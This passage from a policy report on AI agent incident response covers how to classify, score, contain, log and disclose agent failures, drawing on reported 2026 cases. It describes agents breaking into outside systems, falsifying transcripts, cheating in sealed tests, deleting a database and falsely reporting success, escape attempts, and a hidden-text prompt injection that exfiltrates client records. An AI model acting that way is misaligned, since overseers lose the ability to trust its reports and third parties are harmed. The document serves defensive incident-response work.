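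It is not obvious whether to count the visa case as one incident or twenty. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count harm that one model causes across many deployments. A reasonable approach is to open one record for each failure and enter the number of occurrences in it. The visa case would be one incident with 20 occurrences, and nobody could make it look smaller by leaving out the number.

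The next two cases are invented. An architecture firm has an agent that sorts its email. One message contains hidden text telling the agent to send the firm's client records to an outside address, and the agent does so. Its summary of the day's work leaves this out. An attacker instructed the action, so this is a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident. The firm still has to work through the other questions, because its clients' private data has gone to an outsider and the firm may well have legal duties to tell them. If the agent had also deleted its own logs without being instructed to, the deletion could be a separate control incident.

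In the second invented case, a web design company asks a coding agent to speed up a customer's online shop. The agent has the password to the live database and deletes the database while rearranging its tables. It then reports that the work went well. A backup restores everything except the last day's orders. Nobody told the agent to delete the database, and telling it not to would have seemed too obvious. This is a control incident. It is debatable whether it is also a cybersecurity incident, because the statutory definition refers to threats "without lawful authority" and the company had given the agent the password. Either way, the company should tell its customer, and its contract probably requires it to.

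Destructive mistakes by coding agents are common enough for developers to test for them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's results, gives rates of 18 to 25 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in one set of tests, compared with 40 to 48 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. In those tests, the evaluators supplied the beginning of the model's response, so rates in ordinary work are probably much lower.

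Cheating inside a sealed test is the hardest of the five cases to classify. Suppose an agent finds the answers to a set of problems and submits them as its own work in many runs. Nobody told it to do this, and it broke an implicit rule to solve the problems itself. Read literally, the definition may cover this if the action is "significant". But testing routinely turns up such cheating, and alerting the incident team each time would make little sense. It should become a control incident when the agent tampers with the scorer or the monitors, or when the test turns out not to be sealed. Even the routine cases should go into a searchable record, because OpenAI's trouble began with an agent looking for a way round an impossible task.

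The fifth case is an escape attempt that a safeguard stops. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for aggressive probing of a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. If the agent had not got past any barrier, this is a near miss. A blocked attempt still indicates risk, because no classifier is certain to recognise the next one, and the alert shows what the agent will try. If the agent had already defeated an inner barrier when an outer one stopped it, the event is a control incident, however well the outer one worked.

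### An example severity scale

Each incident needs a severity level, which determines who is told, how quickly, and how deeply the incident is investigated. The agencies advise companies to have a scoring method but list "Incident Severity Scores" as future work, so there was no official scale to copy in October 2026.

When Anthropic assessed its earlier security incidents, it counted in the models' favour that they had kept to the exercise, had each acted alone and had not tried to hide anything. The scale below combines factors like these, which mostly concern the model's behaviour, with damage and recovery, the main concerns of conventional cybersecurity grading. The scale is illustrative, and no agency has endorsed it.

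| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | None | Nuisance or small cost | Serious loss, or exposure of private data | Injury, or failure of an essential service |
| Reach | Test environment only | Operator's other systems | One outside party | Several outside parties |
| Reversibility | Nothing to undo | Fully reversible within a day | Partly or slowly reversible | Permanent |
| Concealment | Full and accurate record | Agent left the action out of its report | Agent gave a false account | Agent altered records or evaded monitoring |
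| Recurrence | First known case | Repeated within one task or test | Repeated over weeks or in many runs | Repeated after a fix |

A total score of 0 to 3 is low, 4 to 7 moderate, 8 to 11 high and 12 to 15 critical. Any case that scores 3 for harm is critical regardless of the total. Without that rule, an incident in which an agent killed one person could be rated high rather than critical if the agent had kept honest records and had never caused a death before.

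Concealment has its own row because it affects how far investigators can trust everything else. Researchers at Anthropic have described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The row is based on what the agent reported, so nobody has to prove that the agent meant to deceive.

| Case | Harm | Reach | Reversibility | Concealment | Recurrence | Total | What limited the damage |
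|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | 1 | 2 | 1 | ? | 2 | 6 to 9 | No known safeguard of Anthropic's |
| Hijacked email agent | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | Nothing |
| Deleted database | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | A backup |
| Cheating in a sealed test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | The sealed environment |
| Blocked escape, tried several times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | An automatic block |

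The visa case is scored as a range because Anthropic deliberately gave little detail about its October cases, and the public accounts do not establish whether the model reported its submissions accurately. An unknown should not count as zero, because a company could then lower its score by not investigating.

Some of the results are debatable. The cheating agent harmed nobody, but it is rated at the same level that the visa case might reach. A developer that relies on test results to decide whether a model is safe may agree with that rating, but a deployer probably won't. Either could give harm more weight. The table has no row for coordination between agents, and a company that runs thousands of agents at once should probably add one.

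A bigger problem is that the total describes only what happened, when what could have happened matters more for a near miss. *Event Risk Scoring*, from the risk management company DNV, describes methods that start from the potential accident and score the barriers that did not fail. DNV warns that imagining a different outcome is subjective and that scores can vary between users. Having two people score each case separately and discuss the differences would help.

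The electricity industry has a simpler method. Intelex's *Safety Classification and Learning Model* (2026) explains how the Edison Electric Institute, a US trade association, sorts high-energy events, such as a heavy object falling. An event that causes no serious injury still goes into the top tier for learning, together with serious injuries, if no direct control was in place. If a direct control was in place, it goes into the second tier.

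If we applied these tiers to agents, the blocked escape would fall in the second. If the same attempt had failed only because a website happened to be down, it would fall in the first, even though both would score about the same in the table above. This is why the table includes its last column. The visa case is harder to classify because people may disagree about whether a false application is dangerous enough to count as "high energy".

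### Whether near misses would swamp the system

Including near misses could produce far more reports than anyone can read. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* says that Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found the model circumventing restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of its completions. A rate of 0.01 per cent across 481 million transcripts, the number Anthropic searched, would be about 48,000 cases. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the rate is for completions rather than transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues point out that people have to check and sort alerts, and that this burden may grow as monitoring expands.

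Accident investigators already have this problem with far fewer incidents. Greenwell, Knight and Strunk note that investigative agencies lack the resources to examine every incident fully, and that most aviation agencies set priorities by the severity of the loss. Because near misses involve no loss, this method would discard all of them, including those that were harmless only by luck.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for cases in which a model had actually reached the internet, and found four. This suggests that a narrow question can reduce an enormous record to something a few people can investigate. It does not show that near misses are rare, because the count excludes blocked attempts, which could be far more numerous.

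The volume of near misses is a good reason not to send each one to a government office as a separate report, but a much weaker reason not to record them. A company can log every near miss, report routine ones as periodic totals, and write individual reports on those that are new, recurring or not stopped by any safeguard. Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can reveal what almost fails repeatedly, and totals are enough to show much of this. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for near misses in AI, so the right thresholds will have to come from experience.

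### Whether hijacked agents belong in the definition

The US definition of a control incident excludes hijacked agents, so a deployer that adopted only that definition would have no category for intentional attacks. Yet a deployer whose agent has emailed client records to a stranger does not much care whether the agent acted on its own or an attacker directed it. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investment firm that works for US intelligence agencies, counts both intentional attacks and unintentional failures as "AI incidents".

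The agencies would presumably reply that a hijacked agent can already be reported as a cybersecurity incident. Their guidance is also mainly for organisations that train and test agents, and says only that its practices may apply to deployers. Those developers have a good reason to separate the two categories, because the remedy for an attack is to make the agent harder to fool and restrict what it reads, while a failure that nobody instructed comes from the model's own behaviour or limits. A statistic that mixed the two would make it hard to tell whether either was improving. The exclusion also concerns only the "primary cause" of an incident, so it need not cover an agent that goes beyond what the attacker asked, since that agent is again acting without instructions.

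This reply works for statistics but not for the first hour of a response. When an agent starts sending files to an unknown address, nobody yet knows whether it has read a malicious message, and finding out may take days of reading logs. Staff who have to choose between two procedures at that point will sometimes choose wrongly or lose time arguing. A deployer would do better to use the same initial procedure for every harmful or unexpected agent action. Staff would stop the agent first, then determine whether malicious instructions were involved when they have the evidence. They can change the incident's classification later, provided the record keeps the old one and the reason for the change.

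## Detecting an incident, stopping the agents and preserving the evidence

Staff can stop an agent first only if someone on duty has the authority and the means to do it. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run after the alert of 27 June, and responders to the alert of 19 July took hours to begin stopping the agents. Better preparation might not have changed the June decision, because the staff misjudged what the alert meant, but it would probably have shortened the July delay.

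### What has to exist beforehand

Brennen (2026) argues in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment. Understanding why a system failed can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with it in the meantime. For an agent, the options include switching it off, taking away some of its tools, and requiring a person to approve each action. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a written control policy that matches defined scenarios to intended responses, with software that can carry them out automatically.

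The plan should name the people who may stop a run, including at night and at weekends. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. This is sensible for restarting, but if staff think they must find an executive before they can pause anything, they will lose hours. It would be better to let any on-call responder pause a run without asking, and to let only a named executive restart it. False alarms will waste some expensive computing time, but a company can recover from that.

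Responders also need to know what is running. Saul (2026), who heads the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to catalogue the accounts and keys that each AI system uses. He also wants them to prepare a decision tree for containment, which covers what the team can isolate without breaking production and what it would cost to do nothing. For each agent, or each batch of identical agents, a useful inventory entry would give:

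- the person responsible, and whom to call out of hours;
- the model version, the task and the expected finishing time;
- every account, key and tool the agent can use, including any it shares with other agents;
- the parts of the network it can reach;
- how to stop it, and who is able to do so.

AI Investigations (2026), an unsigned playbook, warns that operators routinely underestimate the access they have granted an agent. Whoever fills in the inventory should therefore check each service's permission pages rather than rely on memory.

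Drills show whether these procedures work. When CISA helped a federal agency with a suspected intrusion, it found that the agency had never practised its response plan and did not review its security alerts continuously. 18F's *Incident response drills*, from a former US government software team, describes a small drill in which staff publish a fake key in a code repository, then practise replacing it and removing it from the repository's history. On a larger scale, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* brought in AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to test a draft playbook for working together.

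To start a drill for agents, the organisers could run a harmless program that tries to reach a forbidden address on a Saturday night, without warning the on-call staff. They would time how long the alert and the shutdown took, then ask someone uninvolved to reconstruct the event from the logs. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone depends on them. The agencies would use AI systems for this only where an agent that went beyond its assigned task could not harm anything critical.

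Finally, the agencies advise developers to create channels through which affected third parties can report incidents. Such a channel is useful only if it reaches someone who can search the agents' network records and determine whether the developer's agents were involved, which an ordinary customer service address will not do. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complains that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. He has a point, since a victim must guess which developer to contact before using its channel. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had caught and contained its intruder without knowing who was responsible.

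### How incidents come to light

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief from September 2026, says the public has learned of recent agent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. The table compares how people first noticed the incidents, which often differs from how the public heard of them.

| Route | Incidents of 2026 | Main weakness |
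|---|---|---|
| Automated alert | The break-in at Hugging Face, flagged by its own software; the attack on OpenAI's internal systems in July | Someone has to understand the alert and act on it |
| Staff or users | The message board at OpenAI, in May; the deletion of Summer Yue's emails | The news may never reach anyone with authority |
| Victims | The break-in at Hugging Face | Harm has already begun, and the victim may not know whose agent it was |
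| Outside researchers and evaluators | Some of the incidents GovAI refers to | They see only what they test or what a company shows them |
| Later search of logs | Four cases in which Anthropic's models reached the internet; cases behind OpenAI's notices to dozens of third parties | The search may come months late |

Anthropic's visa applications probably belong in the last row, because the company disclosed them in October after investigating its tests and internal use. Google and Meta have also disclosed escapes, but Johnson does not explain how either company noticed them.

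The developer's live monitoring did not catch the agent in time in any of the cases in the table that involved an outside victim. This makes monitoring look worse than it is, because attempts that a monitor blocks seldom become public. Even so, developers can't count on being the first to notice an incident, and they should search their old logs routinely instead of waiting for a scandal.

The agencies want developers to run monitors, check them and secure them. OpenAI was not running its monitors of written reasoning during the tests in question, but it concluded that the guardrails on its commercial products would have classed the incident as unsafe. Testers may have good reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, because refusals would hide what it can do. A monitor that only observes does not affect the result in this way, so it can stay on.

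Permitted hacking is hard to tell from forbidden hacking in a cybersecurity test, because nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack. A monitor designed to detect attacks will therefore raise alarms constantly. It is simpler to check the agent's traffic against a list of permitted network destinations. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend such a list where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway.

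Companies are turning to AI for the rest because there are so many records. Chris Painter, president of the research organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against depending on AI alone, and security experts favour combining human oversight, technical controls and AI. An AI monitor can reasonably do the first reading, but people should still check a random sample of what it passed as harmless and occasionally give it known bad transcripts to confirm that an alert arrives.

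A canary token is a decoy credential or file that takes little effort to set up. Nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it, so any use is a strong sign that something is wrong. SANS, a security training organisation, points out that a careful human attacker may avoid one, while an agent issuing thousands of commands could set one off within the first hour. The defending team in the incident SANS discusses, apparently Hugging Face's, said it should have had decoys in place. In a hacking test, the decoys have to be outside the system the agent is supposed to attack, because an agent that uses one inside that system may only be doing its task.

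### Containment, in order

The first step is to stop every agent in the batch, because others may be doing the same thing unobserved. The switch should take one action, need no new code and work from wherever the on-call person is, which Yue's did not. A stopped agent may leave actions half finished. Agent Axiom's *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* uses the example of an agent that creates duplicate support tickets. Staff first freeze the ticket tool or require approval for it, then check whether each ticket already exists. Where they can't tell, they record the result as unknown and do not repeat the action, a precaution that matters much more with payments.

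Next, staff revoke the agent's credentials. If several agents share one account, ending one session may leave the others working. In that case, NHIMG, a group that trains people to manage machine accounts, advises revoking the parent account and every credential issued under it at the same time. Staff also have to replace the credentials in the inventory and any others the agent could have read, such as the stored secrets that OpenAI's agents found.

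Isolating systems comes third, and the decision tree that Saul recommends is most useful here. Cutting a test environment off from the internet usually causes little disruption. Disconnecting a company's payment system may do more damage than the agent would, in which case it is better to keep the system running and block the agent's access to it.

Responders then restrict the model itself, since another team may be about to start it on a different task. A developer can lock the weights and block new runs. A deployer has no access to the weights of a commercial model, but it can stop its own staff from selecting that version and tell the developer what happened. The developer then decides whether to restrict the model for every customer. That would be hard to justify after one badly configured agent, but it would be easier if several unrelated deployers had reported the same behaviour.

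The fifth step is to look for copies and leftover access. OpenAI's agents, like many human intruders, had created extra accounts. Agents can also leave information for other agents, such as a note in a shared folder that influences a later run even after staff have stopped every agent that wrote to it. The agencies therefore want developers to map in advance where agents could store things or communicate, and to watch especially for ways of copying a model's weights or running the model unmonitored. AWS's *Forensics in the context of security incident response* notes that responders often have to repeat earlier steps, for instance by analysing the system again after containment. If they find a new account or an unexplained note, they should go back to revoking credentials.

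Finally, the organisation sets conditions for resuming. The agencies ask for verified and stronger containment. OpenAI's restart on 7 July shows how a company can do this too narrowly, because the agents still had tasks they could not complete and a shared server through which to look for help. A stricter set of conditions would be:

1. Staff have closed the route the agents used, and testers have tried to reopen it.
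2. The search for leftover accounts, notes and copies has found nothing new since the last round.
3. Monitoring covers the resumed run, and a test alert has reached the person on call.
4. If the task itself seems to have prompted the behaviour, staff have changed or withdrawn it.
5. The executive who approves the restart has read a one-page account of the incident, including earlier warnings and anything still unexplained.

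The fifth condition takes the least effort to meet, and meeting it might have prevented the July restart, because the leaders would have learned about the message board. The fourth can often be met only in part, since nobody can be sure in advance which tasks are impossible. In that case the run should resume with fewer agents and tighter limits.

### Stopping too early and waiting too long

Stopping an agent can destroy evidence. Many agents work on temporary virtual machines that disappear when the task ends, along with any files and running programs. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, says that in ordinary security work, virtual machines make it easier to recover quickly and remove an attacker, but the data on them does not persist, so it is harder to analyse the attack and keep evidence that will stand up legally. In their October guidance,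 the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure, which prevents agents from leaving things for one another but also erases evidence that investigators would want.

The agencies list collecting evidence as practice 5 and shutting down undesired activity as practice 6. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, puts "then" between them, which turns the numbering into a sequence. A responder who followed it literally would copy files while the agent kept running, which would be a mistake in most incidents. At Hugging Face, the agents spread from one server to several groups of servers within a day. In December, Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported that CISA was urging defenders to contain such attacks faster.

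A company gains little by letting its own agent keep running during an incident just to watch it, if it has recorded the agent's instructions, reasoning and actions from the start. The case for watching a human intruder for a while is stronger, because the defender may have no other way to learn what the intruder wants or which other machines they control.

Staff can usually save the rest of the evidence by pausing the agents before terminating them. They cut the network connection, freeze the virtual machines, copy memory and disks, and then shut the machines down. The first two steps should take minutes if automated, and the agent can do no outside harm during the copying. Staff also need to turn off any automatic clean-up of finished tasks. If the model is still in training, they should save the current checkpoint, because further training will change the model that misbehaved. If an agent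 is operating machinery or moving money and can't be frozen quickly, staff should stop it at once and accept the loss of evidence.

### The records an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts with the possible causes of an incident and identifies the information needed to test each one. This information falls into three categories: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The paper distinguishes what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep and give investigators on request. Public incident databases rarely contain the more sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history, because companies contribute to them voluntarily.

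In the invented case of the web design company, the activity log would show the command that deleted the customer's database and whether the agent had recognised that the database was live. System documentation would include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the scaffolding and what is known about the model's training. Investigators may also want access to the same system so they can run it again. Information about the tools would show what the database password permitted and what the database program reported back. Ezell and colleagues mention agents that fail to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not show them every error message. If that happened here, the agent may have reported success because it never saw the warning.

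Agents require some records that an ordinary security log would not contain:

| Record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The exact context at each step: all the text the model received, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results | What the model had in front of it when it acted |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and scaffolding, with settings | Which system to examine, and whether someone had recently changed it |
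| The model's written reasoning | What it may have been trying to do |
| Tool calls, permissions, results and errors | What happened outside the model |
| Approvals, refusals and blocked actions | Whether a person or a safeguard had a chance to intervene |
| Identifiers for the agent, its operator and the account it used | Who has to act on the incident |

Versions are easy to neglect, but AI Investigations advises recording them within the first hours, because providers may update a model silently and within weeks nobody can establish what was running. Even a small change can have large effects. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 brought up an alleged genocide in unrelated conversations because its system prompt had been modified. An investigator who had only the model's name would have looked for the cause in the wrong place.

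*Snapshot the system*, a set of engineering notes, proposes a test, which is to choose a bad answer at random and try to rebuild the exact prompt, the retrieved documents, the tool outputs and the safeguards' decisions. The volume of logs is a poor measure, because even terabytes don't help if the prompt is missing.

The deployer and the developer often hold different parts of the evidence. The web design company would have the database logs, while the developer might have the agent's full reasoning and know which version of the model answered. Their contract should require each to preserve its part as soon as the other reports an incident.

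### Tying an action to an agent and its operator

Investigators need to trace each action to the account that performed it, the agent that used the account and the person or company that started the agent. Under Agent Axiom's playbook, responders preserve separate identifiers for the run, the session, any human approval and the account behind the tool. If forty agents share an account, the log shows that one of them sent a payment but not which one.

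The operator has to assign the agents' identifiers. In the Hugging Face attack, agents named themselves, often after their tasks, and two agents with the same task chose nearly the same name. Wijk and colleagues at first mistook part of that name for a project phase and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it referred to an agent.

The problem is harder for the victim. GovAI wants regulators to require more reliable attribution of agents. A label that an agent presents to each website would help with the visa applications, where the agent used a public form, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, whose attackers were using stolen credentials. In such cases the developer's gateway records are more dependable. If OpenAI had kept a searchable list of every outside address its agents contacted, someone could have checked it for Hugging Face as soon as that company announced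 the attack.

### Why the records can mislead

The log of a long run can be misleading because the scaffolding condenses earlier material. Yue's instruction to wait seems to have disappeared in this way. An investigator who reads the complete conversation will see the instruction and conclude that the agent ignored it, although the model may not have had it when it acted. If the log keeps only the condensed version, the investigator could make the opposite error and conclude that the instruction was never given. Investigators therefore need both versions and a record of when the scaffolding replaced one with the other.

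Replaying an incident is also less conclusive than with ordinary software. The same model can behave differently on the same input, partly because the software running it usually picks at random among likely continuations. Suppose an agent deletes the database in 2 per cent of runs. There would still be a 36 per cent chance of seeing no deletion in 50 replays, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one would take about 150. A report should therefore give the number of attempts along with the result, because failing to reproduce an incident in five attempts means very little.

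Agents may also falsify the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, always on a small scale. If that rate applies to the full set of about 1,300 transcripts, around 90 were affected. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts, and there is no sign that they were trying to mislead investigators. The 7 per cent figure is not a rate for agents in general, because the review covered only agents that had used the message board. It also excludes any falsification that the reviewers did not detect.

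At seven per cent, the transcripts are still useful, but investigators should not rest an important finding on a single one. They can compare a transcript with records the agent could not change, such as gateway logs or the victim's data. If the transcript shows a harmless command and the gateway log shows a large upload at the same second, the log is more likely to be right.

An agent's written reasoning needs similar care. It was useful in the Hugging Face review, where many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. However, Ezell and colleagues cite research by Baker and others showing that when developers penalise a model for reasoning about cheating, the model can learn to hide the intention and still cheat. An investigator should find out whether the model was trained this way. Reasoning recorded at the time is still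 better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards.

Even with OpenAI's cooperation, the outside reviewers had an incomplete record. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct timestamps, and their data missed a small fraction of the agents' communication. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. They delegated much of the reading to other AI agents because there was so much material, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited verbatim quotation of the reasoning of the agents under review to thirty snippets, so readers of the published review cannot check some paraphrases against the original text.

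### Storage, retention and privacy

Logs should be stored where the agent can't alter them. Microsoft recommends keeping incident evidence in immutable cloud storage, where no one can change or delete a file for a set period. Logs have to be copied there as the agent works, because immutable storage can't protect against falsification that happened before the copy was made. The storage also needs separate administrators and credentials, since OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of research servers. Brennen recommends that the response policy include instructions for chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence and what they did with it.

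How long to keep logs depends on how long incidents take to come to light. OpenAI's alert sounded on 19 July, but the first messages dated from May. With a 30-day limit, the company would have had no logs from before 19 June. Anthropic's first visa application was also in May, and the company disclosed it in October. Keeping logs for six months would have covered both cases, though not by much.

Keeping everything for that long is expensive and intrusive. An email agent's log contains the emails, including those from people who never agreed to deal with an agent. *Snapshot the system* suggests keeping full records for declared incidents, samples for high-risk activity and redacted records for ordinary analysis. With sampling, though, the company may discover months later that the important run was not in the sample. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short entry for about a year for every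 action that affects anything outside the agent's own workspace. Each entry would give the time, tool, target and identifiers. The full text can be deleted much sooner unless someone declares an incident, which should suspend deletion immediately. If an old entry later turns out to matter, the company can at least work out whom the agent affected.

Companies should redact a copy and keep the original intact, because removing names from a prompt also removes part of what the model saw. Access to the original should require a stated reason and leave a record. Companies also have to reconcile keeping these records with privacy law and with promises to delete customers' data, which is easier to do in the contract than during an incident. GovAI wants regulators to specify what data developers must preserve. NIST lists monitoring and evidence collection as future work, so for now companies have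 to settle many of these details themselves.

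## Telling the people affected and the public

A developer with good logs can work out whose systems its agent entered, but the owners of those systems often don't know about the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the organisations Claude broke into during the security tests Anthropic disclosed in July had noticed before Anthropic told them. Victims who don't know that a password was stolen have no reason to change it, and the developer's notice may be the only way they find out.

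Better monitoring can shorten the detection delay, but the notification delay, which runs from detection until the developer tells a given recipient, depends mostly on people's decisions. A company may tell the victim in a week and the public in two months. Hoefer similarly finds at least three "clocks" in a Philadelphia case, which is the first case in the table below. The number after each detection date is how many days had passed since the agent's action, and the last two columns count days from detection.

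| Case | Agent's action | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | 9 October (11) |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | 12 August at the latest (54) | 10 September (29) | 23 September (42) |
| Three companies entered during an outside test (Google) | ? | ? | ? | After nearly two months |
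| Hugging Face, for comparison (OpenAI) | 11 July | 19 July (8) | 20 July (1) | 21 July (2) |

The developer chooses which detection date to enter in the third column, and this choice can make a notification delay look shorter than it was. A developer that dates detection from the meeting where managers agreed they had an incident may leave several weeks out of the record. It should enter the day someone first saw the evidence, and record the date of the meeting separately.

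### Philadelphia: mostly a detection problem

At 11:27 on a Saturday night in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's page about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to recall seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and asked the police to get in touch. Lund (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the homicide investigators, though officials did not explain why.

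Anthropic said that the model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The police objected to the lack of safeguards and to a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident". The incident went undetected for 72 of the 81 days before Anthropic told them, so if Anthropic had notified them within an hour of detection, they would have known only nine days sooner. Anthropic's main change was to suspend live internet access for its internal evaluations, which was meant to prevent such actions rather than speed up reporting.

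Nine days is still a long time for a notice this simple. Anthropic knew which form the model had submitted and what it had written, and the police needed little else to find the tip and discard it. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have been following a false lead while the company prepared its report.

### The Medicare portal: a month of investigation and a mistaken notice

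OpenAI asked an experimental model to research how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics service run by Services Australia, which administers the national health insurance system, Medicare. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

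According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived, so part of the delay occurred within the government.

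The email's description of the problem as a "security vulnerability" may have contributed to the slow start, because the agency's team first set out to check whether the vulnerability was valid. OpenAI was reporting that somebody had exploited a weakness. That is more urgent than a vulnerability report, which concerns a weakness somebody might exploit, and it usually needs different people to handle it.

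The email was also wrong about one of the facts the recipient most needed. After investigating for four weeks, OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but its public statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that relied on the email might not have changed those credentials.

Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in New York on 23 September. He said he was deeply disappointed at the delay in alerting his government. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

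OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation, as Fischer and Presta note. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the committee on 6 October that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

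Kwon promised immediate notice to affected parties, regular updates after that, and a review of tests going back to November 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI will also fund a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The government set up its own taskforce and is considering mandatory reporting, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome.

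*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". According to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had known about the false tip for eight days when Orr said this, and told them the next day. Nine days may count as a matter of days, but few security teams would consider it a good standard.

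### A warning, an update and a final report

Cybersecurity handles Kwon's problem fairly well by sending several notices. The organisation first sends an early warning, within a day or so, to report that something happened and explain what the recipient should do at once. Within days, it sends an update with a first assessment of the damage and corrections to the warning. It sends the final report weeks later, when the investigators understand the cause and can describe the remedy. The European Union's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, uses this pattern for reports to authorities, and nothing prevents a company from using it for victims as well.

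With staged notice, OpenAI could have told Services Australia on 12 August that one of its models had got into the portal in June, that the agency should treat any credentials there as stolen, and that an update would follow within the week. The agency would then have had four more weeks to change the credentials. OpenAI could have used the update, which the agency would have been expecting, to correct any mistakes in the first notice.

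Anthropic's disclosures in summer 2026 show that a company can miss incidents when it discloses quickly. Anthropic told the breached organisations on Monday 27 July and published that Thursday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which adds that neither Anthropic nor the organisations had known of the breaches before that week. Anthropic initially reported three incidents, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth, from January. Anthropic had first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company found those transcripts while preparing material for outside reviewers.

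The fourth victim therefore heard later than the other three. But holding the first notices until the search was complete would have delayed everyone by weeks without helping anyone. The first public report should state what the company has searched so far, so that readers don't mistake an early count for the final one.

### What to put in the first notice

The example below is for an invented case, in which a developer finds that an agent researching timetables got into a ferry company's booking system.

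| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | On 3 March, between 02:10 and 02:50 UTC, an AI agent we were testing entered your booking system without permission. It read several files and created one. Nobody here told it to do this. |
| Accounts and addresses | It used your account "timetable-admin" and connected from the two network addresses listed below. We attach the time of every request we have found. |
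| What it may have taken | It copied two settings files, and one contains a database password. We have seen no customer records so far, but we have read only about half of the agent's log. |
| Whether it has stopped | We stopped this agent and all others in the same test on 9 March at 14:00 UTC. We have also blocked our test network from reaching your systems. |
| What to check | Please change that password now and keep all logs from 1 March onwards. Look for new accounts and for a file called "route-notes". |
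| What is still unknown | We do not know whether other agents used the password. We will write again by 14:00 UTC on 12 March, even if we have learned nothing new. |

The accounts, addresses and times matter most to a technical reader, who can use them to search the company's own logs without depending on the developer's description of what happened. They also help when the developer's records are incomplete or an agent has falsified part of them.

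The entry on what the agent may have taken should distinguish material the developer has checked from material it hasn't. "We found no evidence" can mean either that someone read the whole log or that nobody has opened it. A recipient who has to decide whether to replace thousands of passwords needs to know which. If it is unsure, the developer should advise replacing them, since an unnecessary change does much less harm than a missed one.

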